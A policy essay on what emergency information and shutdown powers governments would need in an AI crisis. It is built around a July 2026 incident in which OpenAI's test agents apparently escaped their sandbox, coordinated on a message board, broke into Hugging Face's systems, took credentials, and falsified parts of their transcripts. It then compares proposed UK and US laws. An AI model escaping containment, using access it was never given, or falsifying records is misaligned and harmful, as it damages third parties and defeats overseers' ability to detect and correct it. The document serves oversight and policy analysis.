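# Emergency Powers to Obtain Information and System Access in an AI Crisis

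## What an authority needs to find out in an AI crisis

When an AI system causes serious harm, or seems about to, a government that wants to intervene must first find out what is happening. The company that built the system holds most of the evidence in its records, on its computers and in its staff's memories. Emergency information powers let an official get that evidence quickly. The official could demand records, answers or access to the system itself, and a company that refused would face a penalty. These powers are distinct from emergency powers to switch a system off. An incident in July 2026 shows roughly what an official would need to find out, and how little anyone outside the company could have known at the time.

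### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which could use software tools and take a long series of actions on their own, in an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had turned off some of the safeguards included in the versions its customers use.

The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They took credentials, private data and source code. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they went from first running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The agents were trying to pass their test, and OpenAI had not asked them to do any of this.

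Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company's staff had pieced the attack together from more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was driving the agents, or even whether the attacker was misusing a commercial service or running a freely downloadable model.

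OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and the next day the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In its public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sells, and described a second, more capable model that it had not released.

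OpenAI and outside researchers published fuller accounts on 26 August. The research organisation METR counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board, about 700 of which joined the attack, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). However, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

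Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the evidence began before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to more of this activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter access, and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

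### Six questions and who can answer them

An official put in charge on 16 July would have only the victim's disclosure to work from. The official would first need to find out which model is acting, because everything else depends on whose it is. The next questions are whether the model is still running, where copies of it exist, what it has reached so far, and what it could do next. Before the official signs any order, someone should also ask whether the proposed restriction would work.

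An authority can use several kinds of evidence. An incident report is a company's own account of what happened. Logs, which bills often call telemetry, record the requests a model received, the output it produced and the tools it used. Evaluation results come from tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour and its safeguards. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Access to the weights, or to the systems on which the model runs, lets an investigator check the facts directly instead of relying on written accounts. Staff can also give testimony.

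| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is acting? | Logs of the attack, matched against logs of what the developer's models were doing | The victim and the developer |
| Is it still running? | Access to running systems; records of active jobs; staff testimony | The developer and any cloud company whose machines it uses |
| Where do copies exist? | An inventory of weights, including saved versions and models derived from them | The developer and anyone who has received the weights |
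| What has it reached? | Logs; incident reports from every affected service | The developer, the victim and third parties |
| What can it do? | Evaluation results; new tests on the model itself | The developer, and outside testers if it has let them in |
| Would a restriction work? | Tests on the running system; logs and testimony about earlier attempts | The developer |

The developer appears in every row, sometimes alongside other parties. Identifying the model took records from two companies, neither of which had made the connection by itself. There was also more than one model to identify. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a third model found access material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the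 same internal service. That third model had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI had no particular reason to name it in a statement about Hugging Face, but an official trying to contain the danger would have needed to know about it.

An authority needs to find out whether any version of a model is still running, and the developer itself may not know. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the unreleased model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a version of the weights saved partway through training) from the same family. An official who asked on 23 July could therefore have received an honest answer that remained wrong until 29 July. Nothing suggests that OpenAI concealed the checkpoint.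 Large developers keep many versions of a model, and a list of them will omit any that the last search missed.

Hugging Face could see what happened on its own machines, but not in the four accounts on four other services that OpenAI's models had entered during the same incident, as OpenAI disclosed on 28 July. Those services would have seen somebody logging in with valid credentials. Only the developer's logs show that these events were connected, so they are the most valuable single record in a case like this one. They are still imperfect, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

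Evaluation results are of limited help in finding out what a model can do. At the time of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running an evaluation of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. A score on that test measures how one agent does on one task. An official could not have learned from it that hundreds of agents, stuck on the hardest tasks, could pool their work and break into a company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the shared message board amplified the agents' capabilities well beyond what any one of them might have managed alone. To learn about such collective capabilities, an investigator probably has to run the model again under controlled conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for outside experts to be allowed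 to do this.

The early July repair was about as close to an experiment on restrictions as a real incident offers. Competent people found a compromised service, rebuilt it, closed the route they knew about and restarted the tests, but the fix held for only about two days. OpenAI later reported that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in these tests. That may well be right, but the company measured this itself, after the incident. An official deciding whether a model could safely stay in service would want someone else to check the figure on the system itself.

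Staff testimony matters because one team may know something that the leaders do not, as happened in the same episode. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were not aware of the board or of what it meant. An investigator who questioned only those leaders would have got sincere but incomplete answers. The logs might eventually have filled the gap, but somebody would have had to know what to look for.

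### Duties, agreements and powers

An authority can come by this evidence in three ways, and they fail differently.

A reporting duty is a standing obligation on a company to tell an authority about defined events without being asked, but a company can report only what it has noticed. On 13 July OpenAI could not have reported what had happened at Hugging Face, because it did not know about it. It did know on 5 July that something had seized control of an internal service, but whether it would have had to report this depends on how the law defines an incident. There was little agreement on that definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It also found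 that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking.

Voluntary access is access to a model or its records that a developer grants by agreement and can withdraw. It can be extensive. METR's researchers worked on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand transcripts. Most were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents and checked only a small number of passages themselves. They reported that, apart from what they flagged, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed scope excluded how well the company's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Research done on those terms can still be useful, but a government deciding whether to let the tests restart would need to know what those limits excluded.

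An information power is a legal authority to demand records, access or answers, with a penalty for refusal, so its holder does not have to rely on what a company chooses to report. California's attorney general has used one to investigate OpenAI. His office opened an investigation in September and served the company with an investigative subpoena, as Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November, alleging at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to Grande (2026) in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. According to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that draws on NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases of lost control over agents,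 of which it had made 27 public. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and it is not clear how much of the information came from the subpoena. If the numbers are right, they give some idea of how much a compulsory inquiry can add to what a company volunteers.

The subpoena came about eleven weeks after the attack, a delay that matters little in a lawsuit but would be far too long in an emergency.

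An authority also needs to know whom to ask, and from 16 to 20 July nobody did. A power to question all frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) at once could help. The authority could ask each company whether the traces that Hugging Face found appear anywhere in its systems. Because those traces included an OpenAI server address, this question might have saved several days, but a company that had not yet looked properly might also have quickly and mistakenly answered "no". OpenAI now claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is easy to claim in hindsight, but it implies that the relevant records already existed and that nobody had read them.

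### Stopping a system without knowing about it

An emergency order is a binding instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system because of a serious and immediate danger. Such orders get the most attention after an incident, but the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House introduced, would combine them with incident reports and the preservation of weights and logs (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

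An official drafting an order in this case would have had no company to send it to on 16 July. On 22 July the official could have sent it to OpenAI, and the obvious wording would have covered the two models that OpenAI had just identified. That order would have cut customers off from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model supplied perhaps one in twenty of the attacking agents and its public version runs with safeguards that the test agents lacked. It would have missed the third model, and might also have missed the checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July unless the official had thought to cover saved versions. The official would have had no way to tell that the order was both too broad and too narrow.

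Investigators can also lose evidence in a shutdown. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service in early July, it cleared the agents' message board as a side effect, though it had kept a copy of the old storage. After OpenAI deactivated the main model, METR's researchers could not query it. A preservation duty is an obligation to keep specified records or weights unaltered, even if no one ever asks for them. It is meant to prevent this kind of loss, and it must take effect before or together with the order to stop.

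There is a case for ordering a stop before asking questions, because an authority that insists on a full picture will act too late. These agents spread across Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. An official can issue a narrow, temporary stop on thin evidence, but will still need answers within hours to find out whether the company has complied, which other models to add, and when it is safe to lift the order. An information power that runs on the timetable of California's subpoena would be too slow for any of this.

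## What the proposed emergency laws would let authorities demand

Lawmakers and researchers in Britain and the United States have proposed several emergency laws for AI, though none of the American bills had passed by early December 2026. Each proposal determines, sometimes by omission, what an official could find out and when. How useful a proposal is depends on who may make a demand, who must answer, what the demand covers, what the official must establish first, how soon the answer is due, and whether any of this can happen before an emergency order. The last of these probably matters most, because an uninformed order could easily miss its target.

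### Two British proposals

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents* on 25 September 2025, with recommendations for the AI bill that the British government was then expected to introduce. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker reports the Centre's argument that the government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis and relies heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which the Centre calls "imperfect and fragile". The Centre also draws on the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that governments should prepare for unlikely events with very large effects.

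The plan follows Britain's approach to biological security and has four objectives: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Under anticipation, the government would secure access to information about threats from frontier AI so that it could assess risks and plan in advance. Under response, it would have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and take part in regular exercises.

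The plan's main advantage over several later bills is that officials would not need to restrict a model before asking about it. But these are recommendations, and whoever turned them into law would have to choose the official, set a deadline and define a crisis. A strict definition could easily undo the advantage, because a minister who had to prove that a crisis existed before asking a company anything would often need the company's answers to prove it. With a very loose definition, ministers could use an emergency power to look through company records in ordinary times. A sensible compromise would set a lower threshold for asking questions than for stopping a system.

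UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations giving a Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that the centre makes available. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with eleven co-sponsors, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" covers large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

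"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a fairly low standard, so a minister could act on incomplete evidence. However, NC12 gives the minister no express power to collect evidence. It would require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey a direction, keep a secure line open to the minister and take part in exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to go through a post-mortem, including incident reporting, before it could restart, so the minister would learn the details before the machines were switched back on. The minister would also have to lay a report before Parliament within seven days of the direction, giving reasons based on whatever the government had learned by other means.

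Another weakness is that NC12 is aimed at data centre operators. An operator can identify which customer is renting which machines and can cut the power, but it will usually know much less than the developer about what a model has been doing or where other copies are. NC12 would also let the minister "take any other action necessary to control the risk" when an operator is breaking the rules. A lawyer might stretch that wording to cover seizing equipment, but it would be an odd basis for an investigation. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026.

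### The Kill Switch Act before and after an order

Of the American bills, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) has the clearest power to investigate. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would give its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend American networks. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, provided the company offers such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

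Before issuing an emergency order, the Homeland Security Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. If so, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, such as suspending some accounts or shutting the system down. As soon as practicable after receiving the order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell users about the order and confirm that it has obeyed. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

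This preservation duty and these inspections arise only after an order, so evidence can be lost before one is issued. The preservation clause would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from clearing the agents' message board in early July, because nobody had issued an order. General American law punishes people who destroy records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, but that does not cover engineers who wipe a disk just to get a service working again.

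The inspection clause has a more awkward gap, because a company would have to let inspectors verify its compliance only after confirming that it had obeyed the order. A company that ignored the order, or never confirmed, would be breaking the law but would not trigger the clause. The inspectors' task is also limited to checking that the company had stopped the system as ordered, though they might well learn how an attack happened while they were there.

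A different subsection of the Kill Switch Act allows the Secretary to put witnesses under oath, subpoena testimony and documents, and open an investigation. The Secretary can do all of this without an emergency order or a finding that an incident has occurred. The wording also does not limit subpoenas to companies that meet the revenue test. If the bill had been law on 16 July, Homeland Security could have subpoenaed Hugging Face for its attack records that day and then sent demands to the large developers, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

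The subpoena power lets authorities demand information, so it is wrong to describe the bill as "shut down first, ask later". But it covers less than the inspection clause. Stored logs probably count as documents. It is less clear whether a copy of the weights does, and permission to test a running system almost certainly does not. The bill also sets no deadline for answering a subpoena, so a company could comply lawfully and still answer too late.

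The other powers apply only after an incident "has occurred". Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes a power over AI systems that *can* cause catastrophic harm, which suggests officials could act earlier than the text allows. The difference is smaller than it seems, because some covered incidents involve no physical or financial harm, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down or hiding a capability from a monitoring system. But officials would need good evidence of what the model did, and they would probably have to use the subpoena to get it.

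### Would the Hugging Face attack count?

The emergency procedure in the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the incident now widely associated with it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) compares this wording with OpenAI's statement that the attack took place during an internal evaluation. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. They probably wanted, reasonably, to spare developers an emergency order each time a model misbehaved in a test designed to provoke misbehaviour.

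OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test, since the agents were trying to pass one. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that although the attack began inside a test, the agents carried it out on another company's production servers, which are not a controlled environment. The government's reading seems more natural. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or say that it must take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI would have an argument to make in court.

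Even if the government won that argument, the attack would have to fit one of the bill's four kinds of incident. "Loss of control" applies only if a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI did intend its agents to do well in the evaluation, though it plainly did not intend them to steal from another company to do so. Concealment from a monitoring system might fit better, given the falsified transcripts, but METR did not report those until late August, so an official trying to justify an order in July would not have had that evidence.

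Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the attack used a model that OpenAI had not released. This difference may matter less, because the bill defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it. The requirement to offer the technology to others is part of the definition of a covered *company*, which OpenAI could meet by selling access to other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also ran a small share of the agents. Still, the bill repeatedly uses the phrase "such technology", which could support an argument that the model in the incident must be one that the company sells.

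The bill would let the Secretary revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered system by rule, but not the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exclusion itself. It might only need to add a sentence stating that the exclusion ends when a model reaches systems its tester has no permission to use.

NC12 would also be hard to apply to this case, because it covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. A research model running only inside its developer's company is available to neither. The FRONTIER Act, another American bill, comes closest to covering the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model and makes no exception for tests. It excludes only deceptive behaviour in an evaluation that a developer designed to elicit it.

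### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9925. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make or release certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

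Section 8 requires more of the official than the Kill Switch Act does at this stage. An order must name the developer and the model, and describe with reasonable particularity what creates the risk. A final order also needs a written finding with its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing this kind of risk, the Secretary must first apply them in a technical assessment. A developer that challenges the order at a hearing is entitled to see everything the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

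Yet none of the section's thirteen subsections, (a) to (m), lets the Secretary subpoena a witness, demand a document or inspect a system. They also don't require the developer to preserve its logs and weights. The enforcement provisions at the end apply only to people who disobey an order. The Secretary would have the burden of proof, but this section provides no means of obtaining the evidence.

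The Secretary may still act before the evidence is complete, by issuing a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without the full finding or the technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days.

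A provisional order could persuade a company to share information. Most developers would want their model back, and would offer logs and test results to show that it was safe. However, a company that suspected the government had a weak case might do better to say little and wait for the order to run out. The Secretary would have to issue any final order while the provisional one was still in force, and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Silence would work best when the government knew least, which is also when it would most need a power to demand information.

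Other parts of the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce indirect ways to get information that developers don't volunteer. Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents, and Commerce could write rules on what those reports must contain. Large developers would have to show Commerce a redacted copy of their annual audit report on request. The Act would require the most access from "very large" developers, which are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that assesses the developer's risk controls, and give the IVO access to records, staff and systems.

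Commerce could use that relationship before issuing any order. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, could require an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident, and could ask to see the unredacted report and the material behind it. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If OpenAI had already had an IVO on 21 July, when it named its models, Commerce could have required an extra assessment that day.

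This access is useful but second-hand. The IVO would decide what to collect, and the material behind its report might not include a crucial log. The bill sets no deadline for an extra assessment. It also leaves the duty to hand over unredacted material off its list of violations that can lead to a fine, so Commerce might need the Attorney General to seek an injunction. An emergency order could apply to any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO. The Secretary could therefore order a smaller company with a dangerous model to stop, but would lack the bill's best means of finding out what the company was doing.

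The two American bills could fit together, though awkwardly. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Commerce would hold the power to stop a model on those grounds, while Homeland Security would keep its subpoena power. Neither bill would require Homeland Security to share what it found.

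### Other American proposals and the position in December

A draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and would bar other agencies from suspending one. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill, drawing on reporting by Politico. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's order would protect companies from a hasty shutdown, but officials would need persuasive evidence before the model stopped. Under section 8, they could stop it provisionally and build their case afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the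 FRONTIER Act.

An older Senate bill would avoid much of the problem by collecting evidence in ordinary times. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025. Developers whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. On request, they would hand over code, training data, model weights and architecture details. These requests would not require a finding that an emergency existed, so when an emergency did occur, the government might already have a copy of the model and people who knew how to test it.

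To get that head start, a department would have to hold some of the industry's most valuable files all year, in case it needed them. Standing access could still miss a lot. A programme that tests models before release may never cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. A copy of the weights contains no record of what agents did, so officials would still need a way to get the logs.

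Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced their SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The outline gives Congress another bipartisan starting point, but what officials can demand will depend on the detailed wording. For example, a few words about structured testing in the Kill Switch Act may exclude an entire attack.

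Trahan proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act on the same day. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under her section-by-section summary, the bill would instead override only state laws that protect the public less than it does. No new bill text had appeared by 26 November. The change would let a state keep stricter incident-reporting requirements than the federal ones. California's subpoena to OpenAI might be safe under either version if it rests on a general law, because the July text already exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

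The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, newly elected as House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise it lapses in January and will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have majorities in the new House and Senate, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what form any AI effort will take and that states may move faster. President Trump remains an obstacle, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hold the industry back.

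### Which proposals let officials investigate first

The table compares only the information provisions. The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act each have two rows because officials would get different evidence at different times.

| Proposal | Who could demand it, and from whom | What they could get | What they must establish first | How fast | Before an emergency order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
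| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | The UK government, from AI companies | Information about threats and incidents | A crisis, for the emergency powers | For the drafters to decide | Yes |
| NC12 | A UK minister, from data centre operators | Incident reports in a post-mortem | Reasonable grounds to believe there is an AI emergency | Before the data centre restarts | No |
| Kill Switch Act: subpoena | Homeland Security; no limit on recipients | Testimony and documents | Nothing beyond a link to the Act | No deadline | Yes |
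| Kill Switch Act: preservation and inspection | Homeland Security, from the company under the order | Preserved weights and telemetry; checks on compliance | A covered incident has occurred | As soon as practicable | No |
| FRONTIER Act: section 8 | Commerce, from the developer | No compulsory evidence | Imminent catastrophic risk, at least provisionally | No deadline, because there is no demand | No |
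| FRONTIER Act: extra assessment | Commerce, from a very large developer or its IVO | An assessment, and the material behind it on request | A need to check findings, fixes or changes in risk | No deadline | Yes |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy, from developers above the computing threshold | Code, training data and weights | No emergency needed | On request | Yes |

Of the two House bills, the Kill Switch Act, despite its name, would give officials the better chance to investigate before they decide. The FRONTIER Act would allow some investigation first, but only through private assessors and only at the largest companies. Under NC12, officials would have to decide first and rely on other laws for evidence.

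Congress could fill these gaps fairly easily in legislation. It could give the Commerce Secretary the subpoena power from the Kill Switch Act, and let either department order a company to preserve evidence on reasonable suspicion, before an incident has been proved. Preserving evidence is much less disruptive to a company than a shutdown, so a mistaken order would do little damage. A demand for answers within hours is harder to justify on suspicion alone. The engineers needed to answer may be the same people trying to contain the attack, and a company that receives fifty urgent questions may answer all of them badly. An official would do better to ask first whether the model is still running and where its copies are, and leave the other questions until the next day.

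## Incident reports: routine duties and crisis demands

Most frontier AI laws and bills also require developers to report serious incidents without being asked, so an official facing an AI crisis may not have to begin by demanding information. An official who receives a timely report knows that something has happened and which company to question. But the deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so no reporting duty could have made OpenAI report the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July 2026, when it worked out that its own agents were responsible.

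### How a reporting duty works

A legislature that creates a reporting duty has to define which events must be reported, set a deadline, decide when that deadline starts to run, and list what the report must contain. It should also say what the company must do when it learns more.

The definition of a reportable incident probably matters most. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the term covers tampering with or theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not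 happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The FRONTIER Act has almost the same list but does not require that anyone die or be injured. A developer that lost control of a model for an afternoon and hurt nobody would have to tell the Commerce Department under the federal bill, but not California under SB 53.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Nathaniel Moran, who also introduced the Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, defines incidents much more broadly. Developers would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. The bill covers capabilities as well as events, so a developer that found its model could greatly speed up attacks on critical infrastructure would have to report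 this even if no attack had occurred. Commerce would therefore get some evaluation results without having to ask for them. The drawback is that an office receiving hundreds of reports about minor misbehaviour could easily overlook a serious one.

The reporting deadline starts running at discovery under SB 53, and when the company "becomes aware" under the Kill Switch Act. A cautious company could argue under either wording that it had only a suspicion. The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this by starting the clock when a developer knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has occurred. The FRONTIER Act starts it when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief, so a company could not gain time by putting off an obvious conclusion. The clock still does not start until someone at the company has seen those facts.

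Reporting deadlines vary from hours to weeks. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets an ordinary deadline of 72 hours. Among the federal bills, the Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days and the AI Incident Reporting Act seven. Under the latter, Commerce could shorten the seven-day deadline and would have to require faster reports of imminent or ongoing serious harm.

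The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour report would go to a law enforcement agency. Commerce, the department with the power to stop the model, might have to wait another two days for a report unless the agency forwarded that one.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Matching the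 deadline to the harm is sensible, though in the first hours of an incident a company may not know which kind of harm it is dealing with.

The required content is often minimal. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The FRONTIER Act would require much the same, plus anything Commerce adds by regulation. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require the company to identify, as far as it knows, the suspected attacker, the route of attack and any safeguard that failed. None of the three expressly requires the company to say whether the model is still running or where its copies are, which an official would want to know first. Commerce could add both questions to the form under either federal bill.

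Early reports are often wrong, so the rules on updating them matter. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer amend its report but does not specify when it must do so. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a supplement whenever material new information becomes available. Under the EU Code, a developer should update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. An official managing an emergency would need updates more often than every four weeks.

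### Ortega's incident regime

Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests instead defining a reportable incident as any event that weakens a claim in a provider's earlier "national security case". The provider would write this case before releasing a frontier system to the public, as a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat to national security. For example, the provider might claim that the system cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise to attack a power grid, and support this with test results.

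This definition would spare staff a difficult judgement during an incident. Ortega contrasts it with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. If a provider learns that someone is about to use its system to flood a water plant's computers with traffic, the people on call may not know whether this could plausibly threaten national security. They can more easily check whether the event contradicts something the company has already written down. The definition also covers near misses, as rules in other dangerous industries do. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to notify its regulator because a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor was about to melt down.

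A provider could game this by claiming as little as possible, since a case with few claims produces few incidents. Ortega tentatively suggests that a government agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, and a company and an agency would probably often disagree about that.

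Writing these cases is the first of the proposal's three phases. In the second, the provider must notify the agency of an incident immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The agency then coordinates an emergency response if one is needed. The notice can be a short account of the events, their effects and the provider's response so far. Ortega defends the deadline by pointing to existing rules. American nuclear operators must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, laboratories must report the escape of an engineered organism within 24 hours, and airlines must report accidents immediately.

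The third phase gives the agency power to investigate the cause and then require all relevant providers to improve their safeguards. It could get logs, documents, extensive access to query the model and some access to its internals. But in Ortega's proposal, this power begins only once the immediate threat is over. In the paper's worked example, in which a criminal uses a model to send deceptive emails to power grid staff, the provider calls the agency after six hours and the agency starts investigating 20 days later. This timing works well for learning lessons, but during the emergency the agency would have to rely on whatever the provider chose to put in its notice. The power to investigate should therefore begin with the notice.

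### The deadlines applied to July 2026

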